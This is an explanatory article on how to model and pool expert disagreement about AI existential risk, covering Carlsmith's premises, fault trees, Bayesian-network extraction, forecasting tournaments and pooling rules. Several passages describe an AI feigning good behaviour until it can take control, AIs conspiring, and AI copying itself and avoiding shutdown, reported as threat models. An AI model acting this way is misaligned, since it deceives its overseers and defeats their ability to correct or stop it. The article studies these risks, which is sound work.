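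Part of this difference may be about ethics rather than the future. The superforecasters gave a 40 percent chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95 percent. He regards this premise as largely an ethical question, so he sees less reason to defer to skilled forecasters on it. Using his figure would raise the superforecasters' product from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

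The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1 percent, about five times the product of their medians. This could be a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy, and the survey included a question about whether each forecaster's product differed from a direct estimate. But the gap could also arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 10 and 10 percent, 10 and 100 percent, and 100 and 10 percent. The median for each step is 10 percent, so the product of the medians is 1 percent, but the forecasters' own totals are 1, 10 and 10 percent, with a median of 10 percent. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the product of the medians was instead about three times the median total.

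The superforecasters' estimates also depended on how the question was worded. They gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by then, so this route alone implies a risk of 2.4 percent, although over a much longer period. They also gave APS systems an 80 percent chance of being feasible by 2070. The definitions of AGI and APS systems differ enough that both numbers can be consistent, but Carlsmith leaves open whether they justify such a large gap.

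One superforecaster submitted two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness", part of the definition of an APS system, could mean two different things, and Carlsmith averaged them. For another, the data listed a probability of 0.01 percent on several questions. After reading the written review, Carlsmith replaced some of these with entries such as "No answer". Anyone comparing only the spreadsheets would have mistaken both problems for differences of opinion about AI.

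Carlsmith became somewhat less confident in his view after the exercise but did not move far toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record on such long-range questions was less proven, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. Using a shared model showed that most of the disagreement was over two premises but did little to resolve it.

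### Bostrom and Goertzel in one fault tree

A model can be used to compare experts' views even if the experts don't fill it in themselves. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used published writings by Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They expressed the disagreement between the two as different probabilities for three of the six conditions in Barrett and Baum's fault tree.

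The first of these conditions is that people fail to contain the AI. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI of moderate intelligence realizes that its values differ from what people want and behaves well until it is strong enough to take control. Goertzel replies that lies are hard to keep consistent, and that an AI would probably reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them. People could then reprogram it or shut it down. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". They assigned Bostrom and Goertzel similar probabilities of containment failing, because containment also depends on other factors, such as how fast the AI improves.

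Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about whether people can give an AI safe goals. Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build into an AI than anything like human values. Goertzel draws on a reply by Kaj Sotala, who accepts that human values are harder to learn than most concepts but points out that AI systems are getting better at learning complex things.

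If people fail to give an AI safe goals, it might still acquire them on its own. Bostrom considers this unlikely because an AI has a reason to protect its current goals, which would probably go unmet if its future self wanted something else. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, centered on things like joy, growth and choice. He admits that such values could be abstract enough to allow outcomes people would find abhorrent.

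| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied these numbers. Baum and colleagues chose them to represent the two positions and offered them mainly as an illustration. They say they put little effort into choosing them. They thank Goertzel, but not Bostrom, for comments on a draft. They also set the probabilities of the tree's other three conditions to 1 without justification: that superintelligence through takeoff is possible, that humans create a seed AI, and that nothing deters the AI. They consider a seed AI far from certain, so both totals are probably too high. If Bostrom and Goertzel both put its probability at 0.2, the totals would fall to 0.10 and 0.02, and Bostrom's would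 still be about five times Goertzel's. When Baum and colleagues weighted the two positions by their own view of the arguments, they got a total of about 0.25.

The exercise is more useful for showing how the disagreement could affect a decision. Baum and colleagues consider strict confinement, such as keeping an AI off the internet. Bostrom has favored strict isolation for a superintelligence project, while Goertzel thinks an AI in contact with many people is less likely to go wrong. Confinement should make containment more likely to succeed, but it could prevent the AI from learning human values. Suppose confinement halves the chance that containment fails and raises the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals to 0.95. The total then falls from 0.51 to 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.27 with the numbers for Bostrom, but rises from 0.10 to 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.12 with those for Goertzel.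 Each man's preferred policy therefore makes sense given the numbers in his column.

The fault tree also leaves out part of Goertzel's position. As Baum and colleagues point out, if superintelligent minds converge on the same values, an AI that starts with good values could drift toward bad ones. But the tree joins its conditions with AND, so catastrophe can happen only if people fail to give the AI safe goals at the start. Suppose people have a 0.6 chance of succeeding, as the table implies for Goertzel, and a well-designed AI then has a 0.2 chance of drifting into unsafe values. If containment fails half the time, this route adds 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06, raising Goertzel's total from 0.10 to 0.16. Changing the three probabilities in the table could produce the same total but would misrepresent why he was worried.

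### A tree for the "doom debate"

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, led by Sean Herrington, tried to build a tree that people on every side of the debate could use. Each fork divides the future into two cases that cannot both be true. The first separates worlds where AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely from worlds where it does not. If AI does raise the risk, the danger comes either from a single dominant system or from several, none of which affects the risk more than all the others combined. The single-system branch then splits on whether the AI has an internal model of existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it understands which of its possible actions could lead to one. If it does, the last fork is whether it expects its chosen action to affect the risk.

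Each node has two numbers, the probability of the scenario and the probability of doom if the scenario happens. The scenarios at each fork must add up to 100 percent. To get the total risk, one multiplies the two numbers for each final branch and adds the results:

```
P(doom) = sum over all final branches of  P(branch) × P(doom given branch)
```

The table uses invented numbers.

| Final branch | Probability of the branch | Doom given the branch | Contribution |
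|---|---|---|---|
| AI does not raise the risk | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Danger from several AIs | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| One dominant AI, no internal model | 12% | 20% | 2.4% |
| One dominant AI that expects its action to affect the risk | 9% | 60% | 5.4% |
| One dominant AI that understands catastrophe but does not foresee the effect of its action | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 13.0% |

Users can also check their estimates for consistency with the two numbers. In this example, the chance of a single dominant AI is 12 + 9 + 9 = 30 percent, and its three branches contribute 9.6 percentage points of risk. The probability of doom given a single dominant AI must therefore be 9.6 ÷ 30 = 32 percent. A user who gave 10 percent for the whole branch but kept the numbers for its parts would contradict themselves.

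The team describes the branches as both independent and mutually exclusive, which is impossible if each has some chance of happening. When one of two mutually exclusive events happens, the probability of the other falls to zero, whereas independence would require it to stay the same. The team probably meant only that the branches don't overlap. Their probabilities can be added because the branches are exclusive, so the mistake doesn't affect the total. But it could lead a user to set one branch's probability without adjusting the others.

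Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the tree can represent several routes to catastrophe, including AI systems that conspire with each other and a single system that gives a rogue country dangerous weapons. It can also represent the view that AI will reduce the risk. But its total isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 percent, because it includes catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as a nuclear war in a world where AI changes nothing.

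The first fork can also hide a danger from AI. Suppose someone thinks the risk without AI would be 10 percent, and that AI will subtract 3 percentage points by helping to stop pandemics but add 3 through takeover. The total is still 10 percent, so this person would have to choose the branch where AI doesn't raise the risk, the same branch as someone who thinks AI takeover is impossible.

The tree has no forks for how hard alignment is or how well governments will respond, so two people who disagree about these questions can express their disagreement only by assigning different probabilities of doom to the same branches. The tree is therefore better suited to a dispute about whether one AI will dominate than to the disputes between Bostrom and Goertzel.

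### Automatic translation into Bayesian networks

Building a shared model from written arguments takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Valentin Jakob Meyer's 2025 thesis at the University of Bayreuth, estimates that formalizing one argument by hand in the MTAIR project took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. His system, AMTAIR, uses language models to automate most of this work.

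In Meyer's first attempts, the language model got about half the variables subtly wrong and reversed some of the arrows. Its probabilities had no clear connection to the text, and repeated runs gave different structures. He therefore divided the task into two stages, which he describes in the chapter *AMTAIR*. In the first, the language model writes an indented outline of the argument's main variables and which ones influence which, so that a person can check it. The software then writes a question for every probability the network needs. In the second, the language model answers these questions, using the author's numbers where it can find them and otherwise converting phrases such as "very likely" into numbers such as 0.85. Where the text gives no guidance, the design calls for the least committal value. Ordinary software then builds and displays the network.

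When Meyer applied this to Carlsmith's report, the result had 23 variables, 29 arrows and more than 100 probability questions, compared with Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith had not stated most of the extra probabilities, so the language model had to infer them from the text.

An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, reports an F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 for extracting structure from well-organized arguments. An F1 score is 1 if the output contains every correct item and no wrong ones. Performance was about 20 percent worse on informal blog posts. In 70 percent of cases, the extracted probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates. These results are preliminary, and the main chapter leaves comprehensive validation to future work.

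The correct answer is also unclear. Meyer had two people translate another paper on AI risk by hand, which took each of them four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The two people agreed on about 85 percent of the main causal relationships, but their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.6 and differed by as much as 30 percentage points. A sentence saying that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably be read as a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Meyer argues in the thesis's *Discussion* that when extraction fails, the original text is often ambiguous in a way that human readers overlook. If so, a failed extraction could be a reason to ask the author what the text means.

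If an extraction understated each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by 0.15, their product would be 0.8 percent instead of 5 percent. If it overstated each by 0.15, with the last capped at 1, the product would be 18 percent.

The thesis itself shows how easily a translation can misrepresent an author. The chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists Carlsmith's premises twice, with different wording and numbers, and neither version matches his report.

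| Source | Six probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | 0.65, 0.80, 0.40, 0.65, 0.40, 0.95 | 5.1% |
| Main text of the thesis | 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50, 0.65 | 6.4% |
| Footnotes of the thesis | 0.65, 0.40, 0.70, 0.65, 0.40, 0.95 | 4.5% |

Both incorrect lists multiply to roughly Carlsmith's 5 percent, so a reader who checked only the thesis's total would probably not notice the errors. The footnotes leave out Carlsmith's premise about incentives and add one about deploying misaligned systems, with a probability of 0.70. Meyer later uses this 0.70 to illustrate how requiring safety certificates might reduce the risk from about 5 percent to 1.2 percent. He attributes the number to Carlsmith's original model, but it isn't one of Carlsmith's six estimates.

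An excerpt from the extracted network contains another error. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208 and existential catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens, and zero otherwise. These numbers imply about a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, but the excerpt lists 5 percent. The 0.208 is the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises, but disempowerment is his fifth premise, where the product is 5.4 percent. Software could catch such contradictions by recalculating every total from the network, but the author would still need to check the network because it could be consistent and still describe something the author doesn't believe.

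### When a view does not fit

An expert whose view does not fit a shared model can leave a question blank or change one of the answers to compensate. Blank answers can make the experts look closer together than they are if an analyst keeps only complete sets of answers. Among Carlsmith's twelve reviewers, this would exclude Soares, who had the highest total, and the anonymous computer scientist, who had the second lowest.

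Changing an answer to compensate is harder to detect. Nanda wanted Carlsmith to add a variable for warning shots, meaning early accidents that alert people to the danger. Suppose two experts both give a 40 percent chance of disempowerment. One thinks a warning is 75 percent likely, and that the chance of disempowerment is 20 percent after a warning and 100 percent without one (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4). The other thinks warnings make no difference. Their estimates look identical in Carlsmith's model, but after a warning, the first expert's would fall to 20 percent and the second's would stay at 40.

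Analysts can look for missing beliefs by asking each expert for a total as well as for the individual steps. Lifland's six answers multiply to 30 percent, but he predicted a 35 to 40 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route, including those that Carlsmith's premises leave out. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44 percent, well below his total of 65 percent. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so he may have trusted his overall judgment more than the product, or he may have had other routes in mind. An analyst would have to ask him which.

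## How can the assumption behind a disagreement be found?

When two experts fill in the same model and get different results, an analyst can look for the source of the difference with *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing one input at a time and recording how far the result moves. To compare the two experts, the analyst puts one expert's number for an input into the other's model.

### Swapping one number at a time

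Suppose Ada and Ben use a model with three steps: someone builds a dangerous AI system, its safeguards fail, and people cannot regain control. With the invented numbers below, Ada's overall risk estimate is 1 percent and Ben's is 20 percent.

| Step | Ada | Ben | Ada's total with Ben's number | Gap closed | Ben's total with Ada's number | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system built | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6% | 3% | 12.5% | 39% |
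| Safeguards fail | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| Control not regained | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% | 21% | 4% | 84% |

The three swaps add up to a third of the gap in Ada's model and almost twice the gap in Ben's. The totals differ because the models multiply the probabilities of the steps, so changing one probability changes the result more when the others are high.

The same thing happens if the analyst turns Ada's model into Ben's by changing all three numbers in turn. Changing the third step first adds 4 points, but changing it last adds 16. *Shapley values* remove this dependence on order by averaging each step's contribution over every possible order. Across the six orders, the third step adds 4, 4, 6.4, 10, 16 and 16 points, which average 9.4. The averages for the first two steps are 3.45 and 6.15, and the three averages add up to the full 19-point difference between the models.

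In a model that only multiplies, it is simpler to use logarithms, as in the clinic example, because they give the same shares whatever order the steps are changed in. The third step's share is log 5 ÷ log 20, or 54 percent, compared with 49 percent when the Shapley values are calculated in percentage points.

The shortcut also works for Carlsmith and the superforecasters who assessed his premises. The product of his probabilities is about 25 times the product of theirs. The premise on disempowerment accounts for 65 percent of the difference, the premise on great damage for 30 percent, and the premise on existential catastrophe for 27 percent. The first three premises together account for minus 22 percent, because the superforecasters gave all three higher probabilities than Carlsmith did.

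As with Froolow's survey answers, mixing two people's numbers can produce a view that neither holds. Ben may think control is hard to regain because he pictures an AI clever enough to defeat strong safeguards, while Ada pictures a clumsy one. Even a correct Shapley value only identifies the number they disagree about, not why they disagree or what evidence would lead them to agree.

### Asking people what would change their minds

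*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants (AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field). The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or an extremely long-lasting collapse.

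Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each summarized the other's view. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

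Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side's account of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other side wrote. The researchers acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer.

The participants and researchers also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. Each cell below is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

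| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
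| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would be greatly reassured if alignment researchers became less worried, but the median skeptic's view would not change. Faster economic growth, a common topic in debates about AI, made no difference to the median member of either group.

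Another question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. The median probability was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent among the skeptics. Participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no effect. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others saw it as evidence that people could control such systems. So even if the groups agreed on how fast the economy will grow, they could still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

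### Measuring what a question is worth

The institute used two measures to rank the cruxes. *Value of information* (VOI) is how much one person can expect to learn about the final outcome from the answer to a question. Let *U* be the final outcome, here an existential catastrophe, and *c* the event in the question:

```
VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

KL(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))
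```

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability *p* has moved from an old one, *q*. A question scores well if its answer would change the person's estimate a lot and both answers are reasonably likely. A question about a terrifying event that has almost no chance of happening scores poorly.

One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 percent. She gave the evaluator's finding a 31.5 percent chance. Her risk estimate would rise to 30.5 percent if it happened and fall to 19.4 percent if it did not. The two divergences are 0.0153 and 0.0036, so the VOI is 0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036 = 0.0073. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of 0.538 for her, so the question provides about 1.4 percent of the maximum. For at least half the participants in each group, the best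 question on the list provided 5 to 10 percent of the maximum.

*Value of discrimination* (VOD) is the amount by which a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement *D* is the sum of the two divergences, which simplifies to a difference in probabilities times a difference in log odds:

```
D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a) = (a − b) × (ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b)))

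VOD = D(now) − [p × D(if c) + (1 − p) × D(if not c)]
```

Here *p* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for *c*, calculated as the geometric mean of their odds. A negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more after learning the answer. The next table compares Yael with Blake, a skeptic who gave the evaluator's finding a 15 percent chance.

| Situation | Yael | Blake | Gap in points | *D* |
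|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 | 1.13 |
| The evaluator finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 | 1.60 |
| The evaluator does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 | 0.92 |

The compromise probability is 22 percent, so the expected disagreement is 0.22 × 1.60 + 0.78 × 0.92 = 1.07. The VOD, or expected reduction in disagreement, is 0.06, about 5 percent of the current disagreement. Yael and Blake were the median pair. Among the questions resolving by 2030, this one was most often the best for bringing a skeptic and a concerned participant together.

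Rosenberg and colleagues describe the 5 percent as a narrowing from 22.7 to about 21.5 points, which they got by applying the percentage for *D* to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives 21.7, so the expected narrowing is about one point.

Even that convergence depends on the compromise between their forecasts. If we use Yael's own 31.5 percent chance that the evaluator finds something, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because her possible future estimates have to average out to her present one and Blake's estimate hardly moves. If we use Blake's 15 percent, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The predicted convergence therefore comes almost entirely from giving some weight to Blake's view that the evaluator will probably find nothing, a result that would make Yael less worried.

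A very low estimate also limits how much a person can expect to change it. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent. Two people whose estimates are far apart can rarely expect the answer to one question to bring them together, because if they both thought that was likely, their estimates would already be closer.

The answers were also unstable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. When the concerned participants had about ten minutes to answer, their median estimate of the risk if these disasters happened was 37 percent. When they had about an hour, it was 17 percent, below their initial estimate of 25 percent. With so few participants, most of the differences in the cruxes' rankings could be due to chance.

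### A longer period and a wider set of harms

The two groups agreed much more on some other questions. Both expected AI to surpass human thinking in more than 95 percent of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. The researchers also asked about a wider set of harms caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a very large fall in human well-being.

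| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

At the end of the project, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period by almost a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore came from counting the wider set of harms, although that change increased the gap from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period then reduced the gap to 10 points.

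The skeptics thought AI could do harm, but many expected change to take longer and doubted that even a very capable AI could kill everyone. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics. This question is itself ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that truly represented their interests.

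Some of the remaining disagreement has little to do with AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the many animals that died out after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that humanity would soon die out, and the concerned group to the claim that humanity would survive alongside something smarter. This difference also affected how they built their arguments. One concerned participant noticed that skeptics listed what must go wrong for extinction, while the concerned listed what must go right for survival. Soares's exchange with Carlsmith showed that this choice alone can reverse a conclusion.

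### Growing a tree from interviews

The adversarial collaboration relied on the participants to think of good questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic way to find them. The institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would help reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then suggested events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would greatly raise their estimate. They chose the best one, estimated the risk again assuming it happened, and repeated the exercise for two later dates.

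The result is a *conditional tree*, a simplified Bayesian network that links early signs to a final outcome. A link can represent evidence as well as a cause, as on the MTAIR map, so a tree could include a survey showing that experts consider alignment solved.

The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with detailed rules for judging the answer. One question was whether AI systems would take control of basic administration in a country by 2030, perhaps by freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of its people for more than a year. Eight superforecasters then gave the probabilities needed to calculate each question's VOI.

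For those eight, the tree questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths by 2050, followed by an ineffective response. It provided 6.3 percent of the maximum information, compared with 0.3 percent for the best platform question. In their own ratings, the experts gave more weight to whether alignment had succeeded, while the superforecasters gave more weight to visible harm.

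In the interviews, alignment and concrete harms made up a larger share of the experts' questions than of the platforms' popular questions. But eight experts are too few to establish which questions matter most, and all of them were relatively skeptical about the risk. The popular questions are also a weak comparison, because platforms don't choose them for what they reveal about extinction.

### What has happened to the cruxes since

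One of the 2023 questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The median concerned participant gave this a 10 percent chance and the median skeptic 20 percent.

Either answer to this question should do little to settle the dispute, because neither group treated mathematical ability as strong evidence about whether AI would be dangerous. In 2023, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20 percent if AI solved such a problem and about 24 percent if it did not. The skeptics' median estimates were 0.12 percent and 0.10 percent, respectively.

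The question about an evaluator's findings runs until the end of 2030 and names ARC Evals, now called METR, or a similar project as the evaluator. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that the best systems have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong pointed out that avoiding shutdown could mean renting servers from several companies and restarting whenever one copy stopped, or it could mean breaking into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people who read the wording differently could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the event had happened.

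Only a new survey of the 22 participants could show whether they have changed their minds. The institute's 2026 expert panel can't show this because it involved different people and a different question. People's predictions of their own reactions may also be unreliable. In 2023, concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates. Yet one of them lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 percent during the project, partly because public concern had made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely.

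### Comparing two written scenarios

Written scenarios have no parameters to swap, so writers who disagree have to discuss their scenarios to find out why. In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its effects to spread over decades because people and organizations adapt slowly.

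The two sides wrote a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon but thought it might still fail at ordinary tasks. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Both wanted developers to be more transparent and governments to watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

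The *AI 2027* team still disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether such an acceleration was likely. The team expected automated research to transform the world within about a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change.

The two sides agree about the period before strong AGI, which makes their dispute harder to resolve. If both expect AI to top the benchmarks and still seem fairly normal, seeing this happen favors neither side. It would be more useful to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and *AI 2027* gives dated figures for this speedup. To turn it into a crux, both sides would have to say in advance how different results would change their forecasts.

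## How can the results of several models be combined?

Even when two experts have found the crux of their disagreement, resolving it may take years. An official who has to set a budget before then may want one number from several models. *Pooling* combines several estimates into one by a stated rule. It makes sense only if the estimates cover the same endpoint and period and make the same assumptions about safeguards, so an analyst has to resolve any differences in these first.

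### Three pooling rules

The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of estimates. The *median* is the middle estimate, or the average of the middle two if the number of estimates is even. The third rule is the *geometric mean of odds*, which Froolow used to summarize his simulated totals.

For estimates of 0.1 and 50 percent, the odds are about 0.001 and 1. The square root of their product is about 0.032, which corresponds to a probability of 3.1 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 25 percent, about eight times as high.

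| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 50% | 25% | 3.1% | 25% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 18% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 50% | 18% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Totals from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers | 17% | 1.3% | 2.75% |
| The same totals without David Thorstad's | 18% | 3.4% | 3.5% |

The last two rows count Nate Soares's "over 77 percent" as 77 percent and the anonymous computer scientist's "under 0.001 percent" as 0.001 percent.

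Lowering the smallest of three estimates from 0.1 to 0.001 percent hardly affects the arithmetic mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than three-quarters. Whether a low estimate should have this much influence depends on why it is so low. A commenter on the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person who puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, which is much more sensible.

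Another commenter replies with a case with the same numbers. Nine people guess that they have a one in 100 million chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says one in ten. Here the arithmetic mean is closer to the truth. An analyst who has only the numbers cannot tell which of the two cases applies, including when one of the numbers is Thorstad's 0.00002 percent.

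The essay defends the arithmetic mean because it suits someone who thinks that one of several models is roughly right but doesn't know which. The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent with each other. Suppose three experts agree that exactly one of three events will happen, and each gives 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds gives each event a probability of about 32.5 percent, so the three add up to only about 97 percent. An analyst can rescale them to 100 percent, but then the answer for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

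The main argument for the geometric mean of odds is its record of accuracy in forecasting. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than both the arithmetic mean and the median. However, those questions were resolved within a short time, and no similar record exists for forecasts of AI catastrophes.

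The median is useful when some estimates may be mistakes. In the superforecasters' data on Carlsmith's premises, for example, one person's entries of 0.01 percent turned out not to be real forecasts. An error like that can drag down the geometric mean of odds but barely moves the median of a large group. However, well-reasoned extreme estimates also have little effect on the median.

### Where the estimates came from

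Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right rule for combining estimates depends on how they arose. The arithmetic mean is correct if each estimate describes a different possible situation and only one of those situations is real. They also describe a case in which the geometric mean of odds is exactly right, although *Average probabilities, not log odds* claims there is none. Suppose the starting probability is 50 percent, and two sources each have independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1. Both are overconfident and report 16 to 1. The correct combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of the two reports.

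If the sources have independent evidence and report it accurately, averaging is the wrong approach. The analyst should multiply their odds and correct for the *prior*, the probability that both sources started from:

```
combined odds = odds 1 × odds 2 × (1 − prior) ÷ prior
```

For example, suppose two models each give a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, which is odds of 0.25, and are based on independent evidence. If both started from 10 percent, the evidence in each raised the estimate, and the combined estimate is 36 percent. If both started from 50 percent, the evidence in each lowered it, and the combined estimate is 6 percent. If the two models instead used the same evidence, the combined estimate is still 20 percent.

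AI risk models draw on many of the same papers, and often on each other, so multiplying their odds would count much of the evidence twice. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is easier to defend when the models make incompatible structural assumptions, because at most one model can be right. It is also the natural choice for calculating expected damage. All the models could be wrong, however, in which case no pooling rule would help.

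### Pooling the steps or the totals

An analyst with two experts' versions of the same model can average their probabilities for each step and then multiply the averages, or multiply each expert's probabilities first and then average the totals. The two methods give different results with the numbers that Baum and colleagues chose to represent Bostrom's and Goertzel's views.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Average |
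|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Baum and colleagues published the figure of 0.26. The average of the two totals, (0.51 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.31, is a new calculation.

The first figure, 0.26, is lower because averaging the steps mixes the two views, much as Froolow's sampling mixed his respondents' answers. It is the average over all eight combinations of the two men's numbers, and six of those combinations match neither man's view.

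Whether pooling the totals or pooling the steps gives the higher result depends on the pooling rule. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling the totals gives 0.25 and pooling the steps gives 0.32.

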